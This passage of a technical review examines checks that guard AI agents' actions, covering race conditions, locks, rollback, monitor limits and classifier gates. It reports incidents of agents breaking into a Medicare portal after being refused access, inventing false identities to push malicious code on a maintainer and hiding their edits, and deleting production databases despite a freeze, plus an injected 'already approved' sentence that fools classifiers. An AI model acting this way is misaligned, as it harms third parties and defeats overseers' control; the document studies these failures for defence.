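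| Guard | Unsafe commits | False blocks when the data read had changed | False blocks when it had not | Tasks completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.3% | – | – | 56.2% |
| Block on any change | 0% | 94.6% | 91.7% | 34.1% |
| Block if the data read has changed | 0% | 94.6% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Re-evaluate the condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 73.3% |

The 39.3% depends on the mix of dangerous and harmless changes the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm in practice. The perfect result for re-evaluation is less impressive than it looks, because that guard tests the same condition the simulator uses to decide whether a commit was unsafe. The results for the other two guards are more informative. With either one, agents safely complete fewer tasks than they do with no guard.

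Lyu and colleagues obtained a similar result with their system ATR, which records the conditions that justify a pending action and rechecks those that a change could affect. In 210,000 runs, a rule that discarded the plan after any version change threw out all 84,000 plans that were still sound. ATR kept all of these plans and released none of the 126,000 unsafe actions. The runs repeat only 15 different cases, and the grading used the same rules as ATR, so the results mainly confirm that the program works as designed. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds, while a program that rechecked every condition took about 2.6 milliseconds.

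The models were poor substitutes for a guard. When Zheng and colleagues told them to consider outdated data and simultaneous changes, two models proposed unsafe actions exactly as often as before (41.7%). The third model's rate fell from 34.6% to 30.1%, but it completed fewer tasks. The models' stated confidence predicted which actions would succeed little or no better than chance.

### Incomplete conditions

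Re-evaluation depends on someone having written down the whole condition. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of deleting one part of the condition at a time, in the simulator and, in a later version of the work, on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The simulator figures are shares of all proposals, while the database figures are shares of the cases with a dangerous change.

| Missing part of the condition | Unsafe commits, simulator | Unsafe commits, database |
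| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| The data is intact | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has already done this | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| The resource has the right status | 6.4% | 16.2% |
| Policy allows the action | 8.0% | 20.0% |

Without the policy test, the guard missed every policy change in the database runs. Leaving out the test for intact data did no harm because the test for repeated actions caught the same cases. When both were missing, unsafe commits rose to 15%. A condition with the wrong scope led to the highest rate of unsafe commits, 36.2%. None of the faulty conditions caused false blocks, so an operator who relied only on complaints from blocked agents wouldn't notice the fault.

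This is a reason to use the cruder guards for actions that are dangerous and rare. A guard that blocks the action on any new version can catch a change that nobody thought to include in the condition. For the hospital, a good compromise is to rerun the full resulting-state check whenever a new version appears. The check then tests every invariant on the new state, so it misses only conditions that the invariants omit.

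The agent also needs to know why the guard blocked its change. In the simulator, Zheng and colleagues told agents that the data had changed and gave them an ordinary refreshed copy. The agents tried again in 44% of cases, and 32% of those attempts were unsafe because the refreshed copy was still incomplete. In the later tests, agents retried in 27% to 82% of cases after a version-based refusal, depending on the fault. They retried in 1% to 9% of cases when the refusal came from the guard that re-evaluates the condition, and in 0% to 3% when the message also named the failed part.

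### Testing and writing in one step

A check that runs just before the commit still leaves a gap, even if it is short. Zheng and colleagues' PostgreSQL tests included a check followed by a separate write. When the tests forced dangerous changes into the gap between the two, the check stopped none of them. The check and the write have to be atomic, meaning that no other change can come between them.

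Many databases and services support conditional writes, such as "change this record only if it is still at version 1". If a tool has no such operation, a program wrapped around it can shorten the time between the check and the change but can't eliminate it.

A conditional write may also check the wrong record. Lyu and colleagues point out that changing a refund policy stored elsewhere may not change the version of the customer's order, so a refund that depends only on the order's version would go through under the old policy. The hospital has the same problem. Publishing exports/ changes the bucket's access policy but not scan-17, so the copy has to depend on both the policy and the file.

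### Write skew

Suppose a department has spent $60,000 of a $100,000 limit. Two agents each propose a payment of $30,000 at about the same time. Each payment's check reads a total of $60,000, predicts $90,000 and passes. Both payments go through, bringing the department's spending to $120,000.

Database researchers call this write skew. Two operations read the same data and then write to different places, so neither overwrites the other. Here, each agent adds its own payment record. Peng gives the example of two transfers from different accounts that draw on one team's daily limit. A system that checks only for two writes to the same account misses this conflict.

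The error is harder to notice if each agent instead stores a new total. Both add $30,000 to $60,000, so the record shows $90,000 when the department has spent $120,000. The check would then allow another $10,000 in spending.

A guard that checks whether the total's version has changed would stop the second $30,000 payment, because the first one changed the total. But it would also stop the second of two $15,000 payments, which should be allowed. A guard that re-evaluates the condition handles both cases correctly. It refuses the second $30,000 payment, which would bring the total from $90,000 to $120,000, but allows the second $15,000 payment, which brings it from $75,000 to $90,000. This works only if the test and the write are atomic. Otherwise both guards can read $60,000, just as the original checks did.

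### Locks, transactions and reservations

The simplest remedy is a global lock, which lets only one agent at a time check and commit a change. It prevents write skew, but a brochure upload then has to wait for an unrelated payment. Peng adds that human approval makes this problem much worse. While a person decides, the system must either hold the lock and stop all other work, or release it and check again afterwards.

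A narrower lock covers only the data the rule uses, such as the department's total. In the PostgreSQL tests by Zheng and colleagues, locking the relevant records prevented every unsafe commit without blocking any task, presumably because conflicting changes had to wait. With no conflicting change, the median time with locking was 0.32 milliseconds, compared with 0.20 for the guard that re-evaluates the condition. That difference is negligible next to the time a language model takes to respond, but waiting becomes a serious problem when someone holds a lock for long.

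Databases also offer serialisable transactions, which guarantee the same result as running them one after another in some order. If two payments conflict, the database cancels one. When the agent tries again, it reads the new total and the payment fails the check. These transactions prevented every unsafe commit in the same tests, with a median time of 0.34 milliseconds.

However, a transaction protects only data in the database that runs it, so it can't cover both a budget in one company's system and a payment at another company's bank. Peng also objects that engineers who write such transactions by hand mix the policy into the tool's code, so changing a spending rule means changing and reviewing that code.

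A reservation suits decisions that take hours. While the first payment waits for approval, the system sets aside $30,000. The second agent's check then counts $90,000 as spent or reserved and refuses another $30,000. If the approver later rejects the first payment, the second will have been refused unnecessarily, so reservations should expire. The hospital could similarly use a reservation to keep exports/ private until the doctor decides about the scan.

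Peng's system, MasuGate, combines these mechanisms with separately written policies. Each tool's provider declares which shared facts the tool's operations read and change, and MasuGate protects those facts between the decision and the commit. The aim is what Peng calls policy-state serializability, which means that every execution should have the same meaning under the policy as one in which the system authorises each action immediately before carrying it out.

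In a scripted purchasing test without a language model, MasuGate allowed no policy violations. Two existing governance tools, as Peng configured them, approved purchases based on outdated budgets and stock levels. MasuGate's guarantee depends on the providers' declarations, so if a payment tool's declaration omits the shared budget, two payments could still exceed it together.

### One component with a view of the whole state

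If the storage service can't make a copy conditional on the bucket's access policy, the hospital can send both kinds of change through one program that handles them one at a time. Sterling's Agentic Redux design does this for a whole system. Its central component computes each resulting state from the latest committed one. It would commit the first $30,000 payment, then test the second against $90,000 and reject it.

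Sterling derives the agents' roles and the invariants from an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field. A human expert writes the ontology because language models are worse at that step. A language model then groups processes that use similar data into roles and turns each policy rule and process precondition into an invariant. The central component must enforce any invariant that needs more data than a single agent can see.

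One of Sterling's two applications is billing for drug tests under Arizona's public health insurance. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result may have three detailed tests in 90 days. A patient within 30 days of a positive result may have only one every seven days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a detailed test on March 23, and a quick test on March 26 detects opioids. The clinic orders another detailed test the same day. A billing agent with the old status would conclude that the insurance covers it, but the stricter rule already applies because of the quick test. The central component has both the new result and the record of the earlier detailed test, so it can refuse the claim.

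Sterling's theorem that the invariants always hold also rules out write skew that would break an invariant. Another theorem states that each decision by the central component adds exactly one entry to a log, and that log entries never change.

Sterling discloses that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix with the formal proofs, and that earlier versions had errors. The proofs therefore deserve an independent check. The main result is still believable because the induction behind it is short.

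The theorem doesn't establish that the model derived the right invariants from the ontology. It also applies only to the state that the system records. If the central component records a payment and the bank then executes it twice, the recorded state satisfies the budget rule but the real account may not.

The main drawback is that every change waits for the same component. A simple list of tests may take very little time, but human decisions take longer. Sterling's proof assumes that when the component refers a case to a person, all other activity stops until that person decides. This may be acceptable for one patient's treatment, but a hospital couldn't stop every agent while a doctor considers one scan.

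### Applying first and reverting on failure

Sometimes nobody can predict the resulting state well enough to check it. An engineer who restarts a failing service often can't tell beforehand whether the restart will help. The alternative is to make the change, measure the result and undo the change if things got worse.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply this method to agents that repair cloud services. They measure the severity of a state s as

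μ(s) = w₁·(alerts) + w₂·(broken service agreements) + w₃·(unhealthy machines),

where the weights are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity. The repair agent groups its commands into a transaction. STRATUS records the state before the first command, runs them all and measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if the system hasn't crashed and

μ(after) ≤ μ(before).

If the new state fails a comparison with the earlier state, an undo agent restores the earlier one. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression. The comparison is an invariant checked on the measured new state rather than a predicted one.

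For example, a software upgrade may first shut down all copies of a service. Severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11 once the new version runs, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. If the new version is faulty, severity might rise from 15 to 24 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the upgrade, returning severity to 15. Testing after every command would have stopped the good upgrade at its first step, so STRATUS waits until the end, as databases do with deferred constraints.

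The guarantee is that severity between transactions never exceeds its value when the agents first detected the failure. It rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- A transaction has a limited number of commands, set at 20 in the experiments.

STRATUS enforces the second assumption by refusing actions it can't undo or replacing them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside services, and that their rules may not catch every destructive action.

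The proof also treats the agents as the only source of change, but in a live system another machine can fail during the repair and raise the severity. The temporary rise to 22 is hidden only from the other agents, so customers would still find the service unavailable.

STRATUS was tested on simulated cloud failures from two benchmarks. With GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the best other agent. On average, it took 812 seconds and cost $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for that agent.

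On ITBench, STRATUS repaired half of 18 failures, compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. This result is much weaker evidence because, in eight ITBench problems, STRATUS relied on the artificial fault disappearing when the affected program restarted. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

STRATUS was also tested on the 13 AIOpsLab problems with parts of the mechanism removed. It solved two with a single attempt, three when it could retry from whatever state the failed attempt had left, and nine when it could undo the failed attempt before retrying. The sample is small, but the large difference suggests that failed repairs often made later ones harder. The experiment counts successful repairs, so it doesn't measure how much damage the undo agent prevented.

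### Snapshots of a file system

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) uses a similar method for shell commands. The sandbox directly runs commands that are on a safe list and blocks those on a destructive list. Before running any other command, the sandbox copies the agent's working folder, and it restores the copy if the command reports an error.

In 20 attempts of each kind, the sandbox blocked every listed destructive command and reversed every failed change. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5% for installing a software package in a 250-megabyte project, but the times given are 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. Either way, the delay is under two seconds, though copying a larger folder would take longer.

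The more serious weakness is that the sandbox uses an error code to determine whether to revert. If a command deletes the wrong files without returning an error, the sandbox treats it as a success and discards the backup that could have restored them. Testing the invariants on the new state before discarding the backup would catch some of these cases. Running the command in a separate copy first, and testing the invariants there, would catch them before they affected the original.

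Yan also notes that restoring files can't undo a request the agent has already sent to another system. If the agent has rented a server, for example, the sandbox would have to send a second request, called a compensating transaction, to shut it down. This makes up for the earlier action without erasing it, so the provider may still charge for the minutes the server ran.

### Disclosure and payment

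Some actions can't be undone because they also change things outside the systems the operator controls. If x is the state of those systems and y is the state of everything else, an action changes (x, y) to (x′, y′). Undo can restore x, but it leaves the world in (x, y′), so the assumption of faithful undo holds only if the action left y unchanged or the operator can restore y too.

If exports/ is public for one minute and an outsider downloads scan-17, making the folder private again restores the access policy but not the patient's privacy, because the outsider still has the scan. STRATUS might not even revert the change, since a public folder might not trigger an alert. The hospital also can't replace a leaked scan the way it could replace a leaked password.

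A payment changes what someone else owns. The payer may be able to ask for a refund, but a refund is a new payment that depends on the recipient or a bank, and the recipient may refuse or may have spent the money. Nobody can reverse a final payment on the public ledgers that Yin's agents use.

One partial remedy is to hold outgoing messages and payments until the rest of the work has passed its final check. This works for a confirmation email at the end of a task, but not if the agent needs the recipient's reply before it can continue. Sending is still irreversible, so the verdict has to be valid when the message or payment goes out.

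Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking an irreversible action unless the system that carries it out can confirm, at commit, that the facts behind the verdict still hold. For the hospital, this means refusing to copy scan-17 into exports/ unless the storage service can test the access policy as part of the copy, or the host controls every change to that policy and can keep the folder private until the copy is complete. In the second case, if the website agent later proposes to publish exports/, the check will reject the change because the folder now contains a scan.

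## Harms that the resulting state does not show

When an agent reads scan-17, the hospital's storage does not change. The file keeps its contents, label and access policy, so T(s, read) = s. If the invariant held before the read, it holds afterwards. A check that covers only resources and settings therefore allows every read, even if the agent reads 40,000 patients' scans to answer a question about one patient.

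To limit reads, the state has to include what has already happened. The budget rule and the rule on authenticating customers relied on such a record. In general, the check can replace s with a pair (s, h), where h is the history of committed actions:

T′((s, h), a) = (T(s, a), h followed by a).

A read changes h even though s stays the same, so an invariant on the pair can restrict it. The hospital could require, for example, that the agent read no more than ten patients' records per task.

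### A payment cap for each recipient

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, describes an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. One of its rules caps the total it may transfer to any recipient in a day. The check stores a total for each recipient k and day d, which starts at zero. It allows a transfer of v if

spent(k, d) + v ≤ c,

where c is the cap, and adds v to the total when the transfer goes through. With a cap of $500, five proposals would go as follows:

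| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, $300 to Ann | $0 | $300 | Allow |
| Monday, $400 to Ben | $0 | $400 | Allow |
| Monday, $250 to Ann | $300 | $550 | Refuse |
| Monday, $150 to Ann | $300 | $450 | Allow |
| Tuesday, $250 to Ann | $0 | $250 | Allow |

The refused transfer moves no money, so Ann's total stays at $300 and the smaller transfer passes. The check doesn't need to keep the whole history because the rule uses only these totals.

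The rule depends on getting the day and the recipient right. Ray takes the day from a trusted clock because an agent that supplied its own date could record a Monday payment under Tuesday. If the check identifies recipients by account number, Ann can receive $1,000 a day by opening a second account.

Some rules need even less memory. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The check stores only whether a read has occurred, and refuses every send once it has. For the hospital, this rule would keep scans from leaving by email, but it would also stop an agent that had read one scan from confirming an unrelated appointment.

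Barke and Murali list a more precise rule, which bans only outgoing messages that derive from a confidential source. This is hard to apply to a language model because anything the model has read can influence everything it writes later. If the host can't trace that influence, it has to assume, to be safe, that every later message derives from the scan, which has the same effect as the stricter rule. The hospital could instead have a separate agent, which never reads scans, confirm appointments.

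Both rules also need a complete definition of "send". Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the engineer has to find them all. In an example from Barke and Murali, the log records only when the agent reads or sends an email. The agent reads an email, leaks a password in some other way and then sends a permitted reply, so the log shows nothing wrong. One remedy they suggest is to refuse every kind of action that nobody has explicitly permitted.

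### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider proved a limit on all checks of this kind. His monitor watches the steps of one run of a program and stops the run if the next step would break a rule. It has no information about other possible runs or what the program will do later. Because the run might end at any moment, the monitor can't allow a violation that a later step might repair. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

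A rule that such a monitor can enforce must therefore be a safety property. This means that every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that already breaks it beyond repair:

if run σ breaks the rule, then for some i, every run that starts with the first i steps of σ breaks it.

The payment cap is a safety property because once Ann has received $550 on Monday, no later step can make the run comply. Basin (2012) notes that rules basing access on past actions are also safety properties.

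The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" isn't a safety property, because however long one waits, the confirmation might still come. Ray uses this rule to show a limit of checks on agents. If the check allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, but if it blocks the payment, it also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have followed. A program that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment.

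Once the state includes the history, every safety property becomes an invariant, namely that the history so far doesn't break the rule beyond repair. So in principle, a check on that state can enforce the same rules as Schneider's monitor. That monitor ends the run at a violation, whereas the checks described here usually refuse the action and let the agent try something else. Schneider argues that also allowing this response doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

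A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. "A doctor sees every urgent scan within an hour" is a safety property because a missed deadline can't be undone. But Schneider points out that a monitor can't stop time from passing, so it can't enforce a limit measured in seconds. It could enforce a limit measured in the agent's steps by stopping the agent just before the limit, but the scan would remain unseen. The hospital needs an alarm for this rule and someone to respond to it.

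### Leaks that depend on other possible runs

Suppose a stranger asks the hospital's website agent whether a named person is a patient. Two versions of the agent reply differently:

| | The person is a patient | The person isn't a patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | "I can't discuss that." | "We have no patient by that name." |
| Version B | "I can't discuss that." | "I can't discuss that." |

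When the person is a patient, both versions give the same reply, and the two runs can be identical step by step. Yet only version A reveals that the person is a patient, because only its reply would have been different if they were not. A monitor that sees only the present run can't distinguish the two versions, however much history it records.

Schneider therefore concluded that the absence of information flow isn't a property of single runs, and that no monitor can enforce exactly this rule. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives rules of this kind their name. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of them. A hyperproperty can therefore accept version B and reject version A even though they share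 a run.

One of their examples, observational determinism, requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to an outsider continue to look the same. For the website agent, this means

for all runs t and t′: if the public questions in t and t′ are the same, the public replies are the same.

Version A breaks this rule because two runs with the same question end in different replies. To guard against planted instructions, Barke and Murali propose a similar rule that an agent's output must not depend on material from an untrusted source. Limits on averages can also be hyperproperties. One example is a mean response time of less than one second across all runs, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough.

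In practice, an operator can enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property and prevents the leak. Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent information flow work this way. The hospital could require a fixed reply to every question about a named person, or deny the website agent access to the patient register. Either rule would again cause false blocks, because it would also stop the agent from helping a patient who has proved their identity.

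The hospital could also test the agent before deploying it by running it twice in a copy of the system, the second time with one patient's record removed. If the agent always gives the same reply in the same circumstances, two different replies prove a leak. Language models' output is usually partly random, so the hospital would have to repeat the test many times and compare how often each reply occurs. Even if the results match for every tested question, the agent could still leak information when answering other questions.

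Comparing which replies are possible also isn't enough. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret makes only choices that the original allowed, but it breaks the rule. Similarly, version A might occasionally give the evasive reply to everyone and still reveal the truth nearly every time.

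### An intrusion at a Medicare portal

A check can test only the part of the world whose state it can read. The edge of that part is the system boundary. A resulting-state check can pass while the agent does harm outside this boundary.

In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first made routine use of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in.

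Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email describing the break-in. Without logging in, the agent sent commands through the portal's public interface and got the server to run them. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted data, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

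Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, held the portal's state. Reading the files did not change that state, and the only reported change was the test file. Comparing file lists could have revealed the test file, but only after the intrusion. A check on the portal's access policies might have found no fault, because the policies would show who was supposed to have access, and the agent got in through a software flaw. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Australian investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

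OpenAI had a better record because its logs of the agent's run included the requests the agent sent. It found the intrusion in a later review of billions of runs and had documented it by 12 August, almost two months after the event. It notified Services Australia on 10 September. So from the start, the agent's operator had a history that showed the harm, but apparently no check tested that history while the agent was working.

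It's less clear which rule on that history would have stopped the agent. A list of permitted websites would probably have included the portal, which was a proper source for the task, and the harmful requests went through its public interface. A rule would therefore have had to distinguish a request for statistics from one containing instructions for the server. OpenAI's host could have tested this exactly if the portal's owner had published the permitted form of each request. Otherwise, a person or a program has to judge what each request is for.

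A cruder rule would make the agent stop and ask a person after an outside system refuses it access. This rule might have worked with the portal, since Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal's blocks were clearly telling the agent "no". But it would interrupt a lot of harmless research, because websites often refuse requests for ordinary reasons such as an expired link.

### False identities and a software maintainer

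The other incident happened during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Agents using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

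In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

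No agent broke out of AISI's test environment or attacked its systems, so an invariant on those systems could have held throughout. GitHub's records contained new accounts, comments and a proposed code change, all of which are ordinary there. Recognising the deception also required knowing that a single agent controlled all the accounts, which was recorded in AISI's transcripts.

The project's state never changed, because the maintainer rejected the code. If the maintainer had accepted it, a check on the resulting state would have had to recognise the code as malicious. Even then, the check would have missed the agent's earlier attempt to manipulate the maintainer, because the agent was trying to change the maintainer's opinion, which no system records.

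AISI was therefore best placed to stop the agent, and it could have done so without recognising deception. The rule "agents create no accounts on outside services" refers to an exact fact that the host can record. It would have stopped the agent when it tried to create its first false identity, provided the host could recognise account creation among the agent's web requests. The record would have to cover all runs together, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. If each run began with an empty history, a later agent could use a false identity without creating one.

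AISI noticed the incident because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute says it is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. AISI cautions that its settings were unusually permissive and that, in some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. It also can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covers the incident but relies on AISI's report for the details. AISI planned an independent review with METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models.

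### Facts that need judgement

Another rule forbids Ray's assistant to email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. The host can check the recipient against the list, but someone has to judge whether the text contains personal data. A name and a date of birth are easy to find. "The teenager from the lighthouse who had the second transplant" contains neither, but it would identify the patient to anyone in the village.

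The hospital's invariant has the same problem because it relies on the label "sensitive", which a person or a program had to assign. If the agent writes a summary of ten scans to exports/, the new file has no label until someone assigns one. A check that treats unlabelled files as harmless would let the summary go public.

Ray first assumes that some program answers every such question correctly. The check, which Ray calls a gate, decides on each action before it takes effect and can't undo anything afterwards. Ideally, it would never allow a run that breaks the policy and never interfere with one that complies. Ray proves that a gate can achieve both exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is enough to track whether a run has broken it. That memory may hold a fixed number of values and a counter for each recipient, as in the payment cap.

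### Rules that nobody can analyse in advance

Engineers would like to know whether a policy ever forbids anything before they rely on it, but this can be impossible to determine even with exact facts. One condition that never applied was the permissions condition in Open Policy Agent's tutorial, which matched no real resource type.

Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every policy if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so the question is undecidable for the same reason as the one Harrison and colleagues asked about permission systems. A gate can still apply such a policy to each action as it comes, even though no program can analyze every such policy beforehand.

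The question can be answered for Ray's simpler rule language, in which counters can only go up, each rule compares one counter with a fixed limit, and one recipient's totals never affect the rules for another. The analysis can therefore treat all totals above a limit alike. It also needs to follow only one recipient, because any violation involves a single recipient's total. The problem is then in PSPACE, so it is no harder in the worst case than comparing two access policies with wildcards.

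This language can express payment caps, authentication before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission. It cannot express a rule such as "Ann never receives more than Ben", which compares two counters. If a language allows such comparisons freely, the analysis can become impossible again, even when the counters only go up.

### Misses and false blocks

A classifier has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and it makes mistakes. It typically gives each proposal a score, and the gate blocks proposals that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (violations that the gate allows) but causes more false blocks.

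Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that, for any fixed set of information, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of misses, and no combination of classifiers using that information can beat it. Additional information can help, but only if the classifier uses it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair had the same action and instruction, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, where an attacker might have planted it. A language model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 97% of pairs, counting a tie as half. The figure was 56% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and a model with half a billion did no better than chance.

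Ray measured the tradeoff between missing attacks and blocking ordinary instructions by having 23 classifiers score 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attackers' goals. Repeated trials used half of the examples to choose a threshold and the other half to test it. With a threshold chosen to miss at most 10% of attacks, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the attacks and blocked 78.0% of the ordinary instructions.

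Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 emails from the hospital, 20 of which contain personal data and must not go out. The gate would stop nearly all of the 20, missing about one in every five batches of this size. It would also block about 764 of the 980 harmless emails. A gate that blocked 99% of emails at random would have the same miss rate and would block about 970 harmless ones. The classifier does better than chance, but hardly by enough to be useful.

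These figures may be too pessimistic because the sample is small. With only 17 or 18 attacks for choosing the threshold, the method can meet the 10% target only if the threshold misses none of them. With a 5% target, it had to block everything for all 23 classifiers, and with so few examples it would have had to do the same for a much better classifier. With a 20% target, Gemma missed 13.8% of attacks, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm that it had met the target. The classifiers also saw only short instructions, without the context that a real tool call would have.

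Even a low miss rate adds up over many attempts. If the gate misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of H violations gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

If errors were independent, the chance of missing at least one of 20 harmful attempts would be 18% at a miss rate of 1.0% and 95% at a miss rate of 13.8%. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Repeating the same email will probably produce the same score, but rewording it each time makes the attempts closer to independent.

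### When the gate changes what the agent does

Ray also placed two classifiers in front of a working agent and ran 949 tasks under each condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The gate that blocked 78% of calls prevented most attacks, but the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The milder gate reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

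In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only when the gate was present. The milder gate stopped 29, but another 22 succeeded only when it was present. Ray's explanation is that a block changes what the agent tries next. Some of these differences may also be random variation between runs.

An operator therefore can't use recordings of an agent without a gate to predict how well a gate will perform. Ray illustrates this with two systems that have identical recordings and classifiers. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The operator can tell which kind of system they have only by testing it with the gate in place.

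Attackers can also influence the classifier directly. Ray left the requests unchanged but added a short sentence to the classifiers' input claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 classifiers tested. At the hospital, a line such as "de-identified and cleared for release" at the top of a letter might have the same effect, whether an attacker or the agent put it there.

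A misleading sentence in a letter can't change whether a recipient is on the approved list. The hospital could therefore allow attachments only to approved recipients, whatever the attachments contain, and use the classifier only to block further emails. The classifier should never override a refusal based on the list. Then, even if a misleading sentence gets a letter past the classifier, the agent can't email a scan to a stranger.

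## Stating invariants for open-ended harms

A deleted database is easy to see in the resulting state, but a check will allow the deletion if no rule forbids it. Fortune (2025) reports such a loss from July 2025, when tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. A "code and action freeze" should have prevented any change to the live system, but the agent ran commands anyway and deleted the live production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

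With hindsight, the missing invariant can be written in one line. Let P(s) be the set of records in the production database in state s. During a freeze, the rule is P(s′) = P(s). For ordinary work it could be P(s) ⊆ P(s′), meaning that no change removes a record. Either rule blocks the deletion. But if the check identifies records only by number, the second rule would still let an agent blank out every name and address, since no record is removed.

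Replit mainly changed what the agent could access. Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects the production database even from harms that nobody has listed, provided the agent has no other way to access it.

In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which handles bookings for car rental firms, did have another way into the live system. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes how an error in staging, an area for trying out changes, reached the live system because the agent's access tokens had broad permissions. One call to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the live database and its backups, which were on the same storage volume. An account in the AI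 Incident Database (2026) reports that the incident ended well thanks to Railway.

A careful operator might already have had the rule "every database has a backup". The PocketOS deletion satisfies this rule because it removed the database along with its backups, leaving no database that lacks a backup. The operator also needs a rule that the database still exists, and probably another that its backups are stored elsewhere, which are also easy to write after the event.

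### Why nobody can know that the list is complete

Let H be the set of states that people would consider harmful, and F the set that the written rules forbid. The list of rules is complete if H ⊆ F. A solver can test this only if someone gives it a formula for H, and anyone who had that formula would use it as the rule. People can look at a state that the rules allow, notice that it is harmful, and add a rule against it, but they won't know how many other harmful states the rules still allow. A system described by only 40 yes-or-no facts has more than a trillion possible states, so nobody can look at them all.

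The single rule "no harm to users" can't replace the list if s contains only facts such as a file's folder, label and access policy. Suppose a brochure in exports/ gives a drug dose as 50 milligrams instead of 5. Those facts are the same with either dose, so s is identical for the safe brochure and the dangerous one, and any rule I(s) must give both the same verdict. Adding the brochure's text to s wouldn't be enough, because the harm also depends on the right dose, who will read the brochure, and whether a pharmacist would catch the mistake.

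The reason for a change can also matter. Deleting a patient's record may be right if the patient asked for it and wrong if the agent confused two names, but both deletions leave the same records behind. The hospital could add the patient's request to the recorded history, but someone has to think of this case first.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same difficulty for a rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a language model. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

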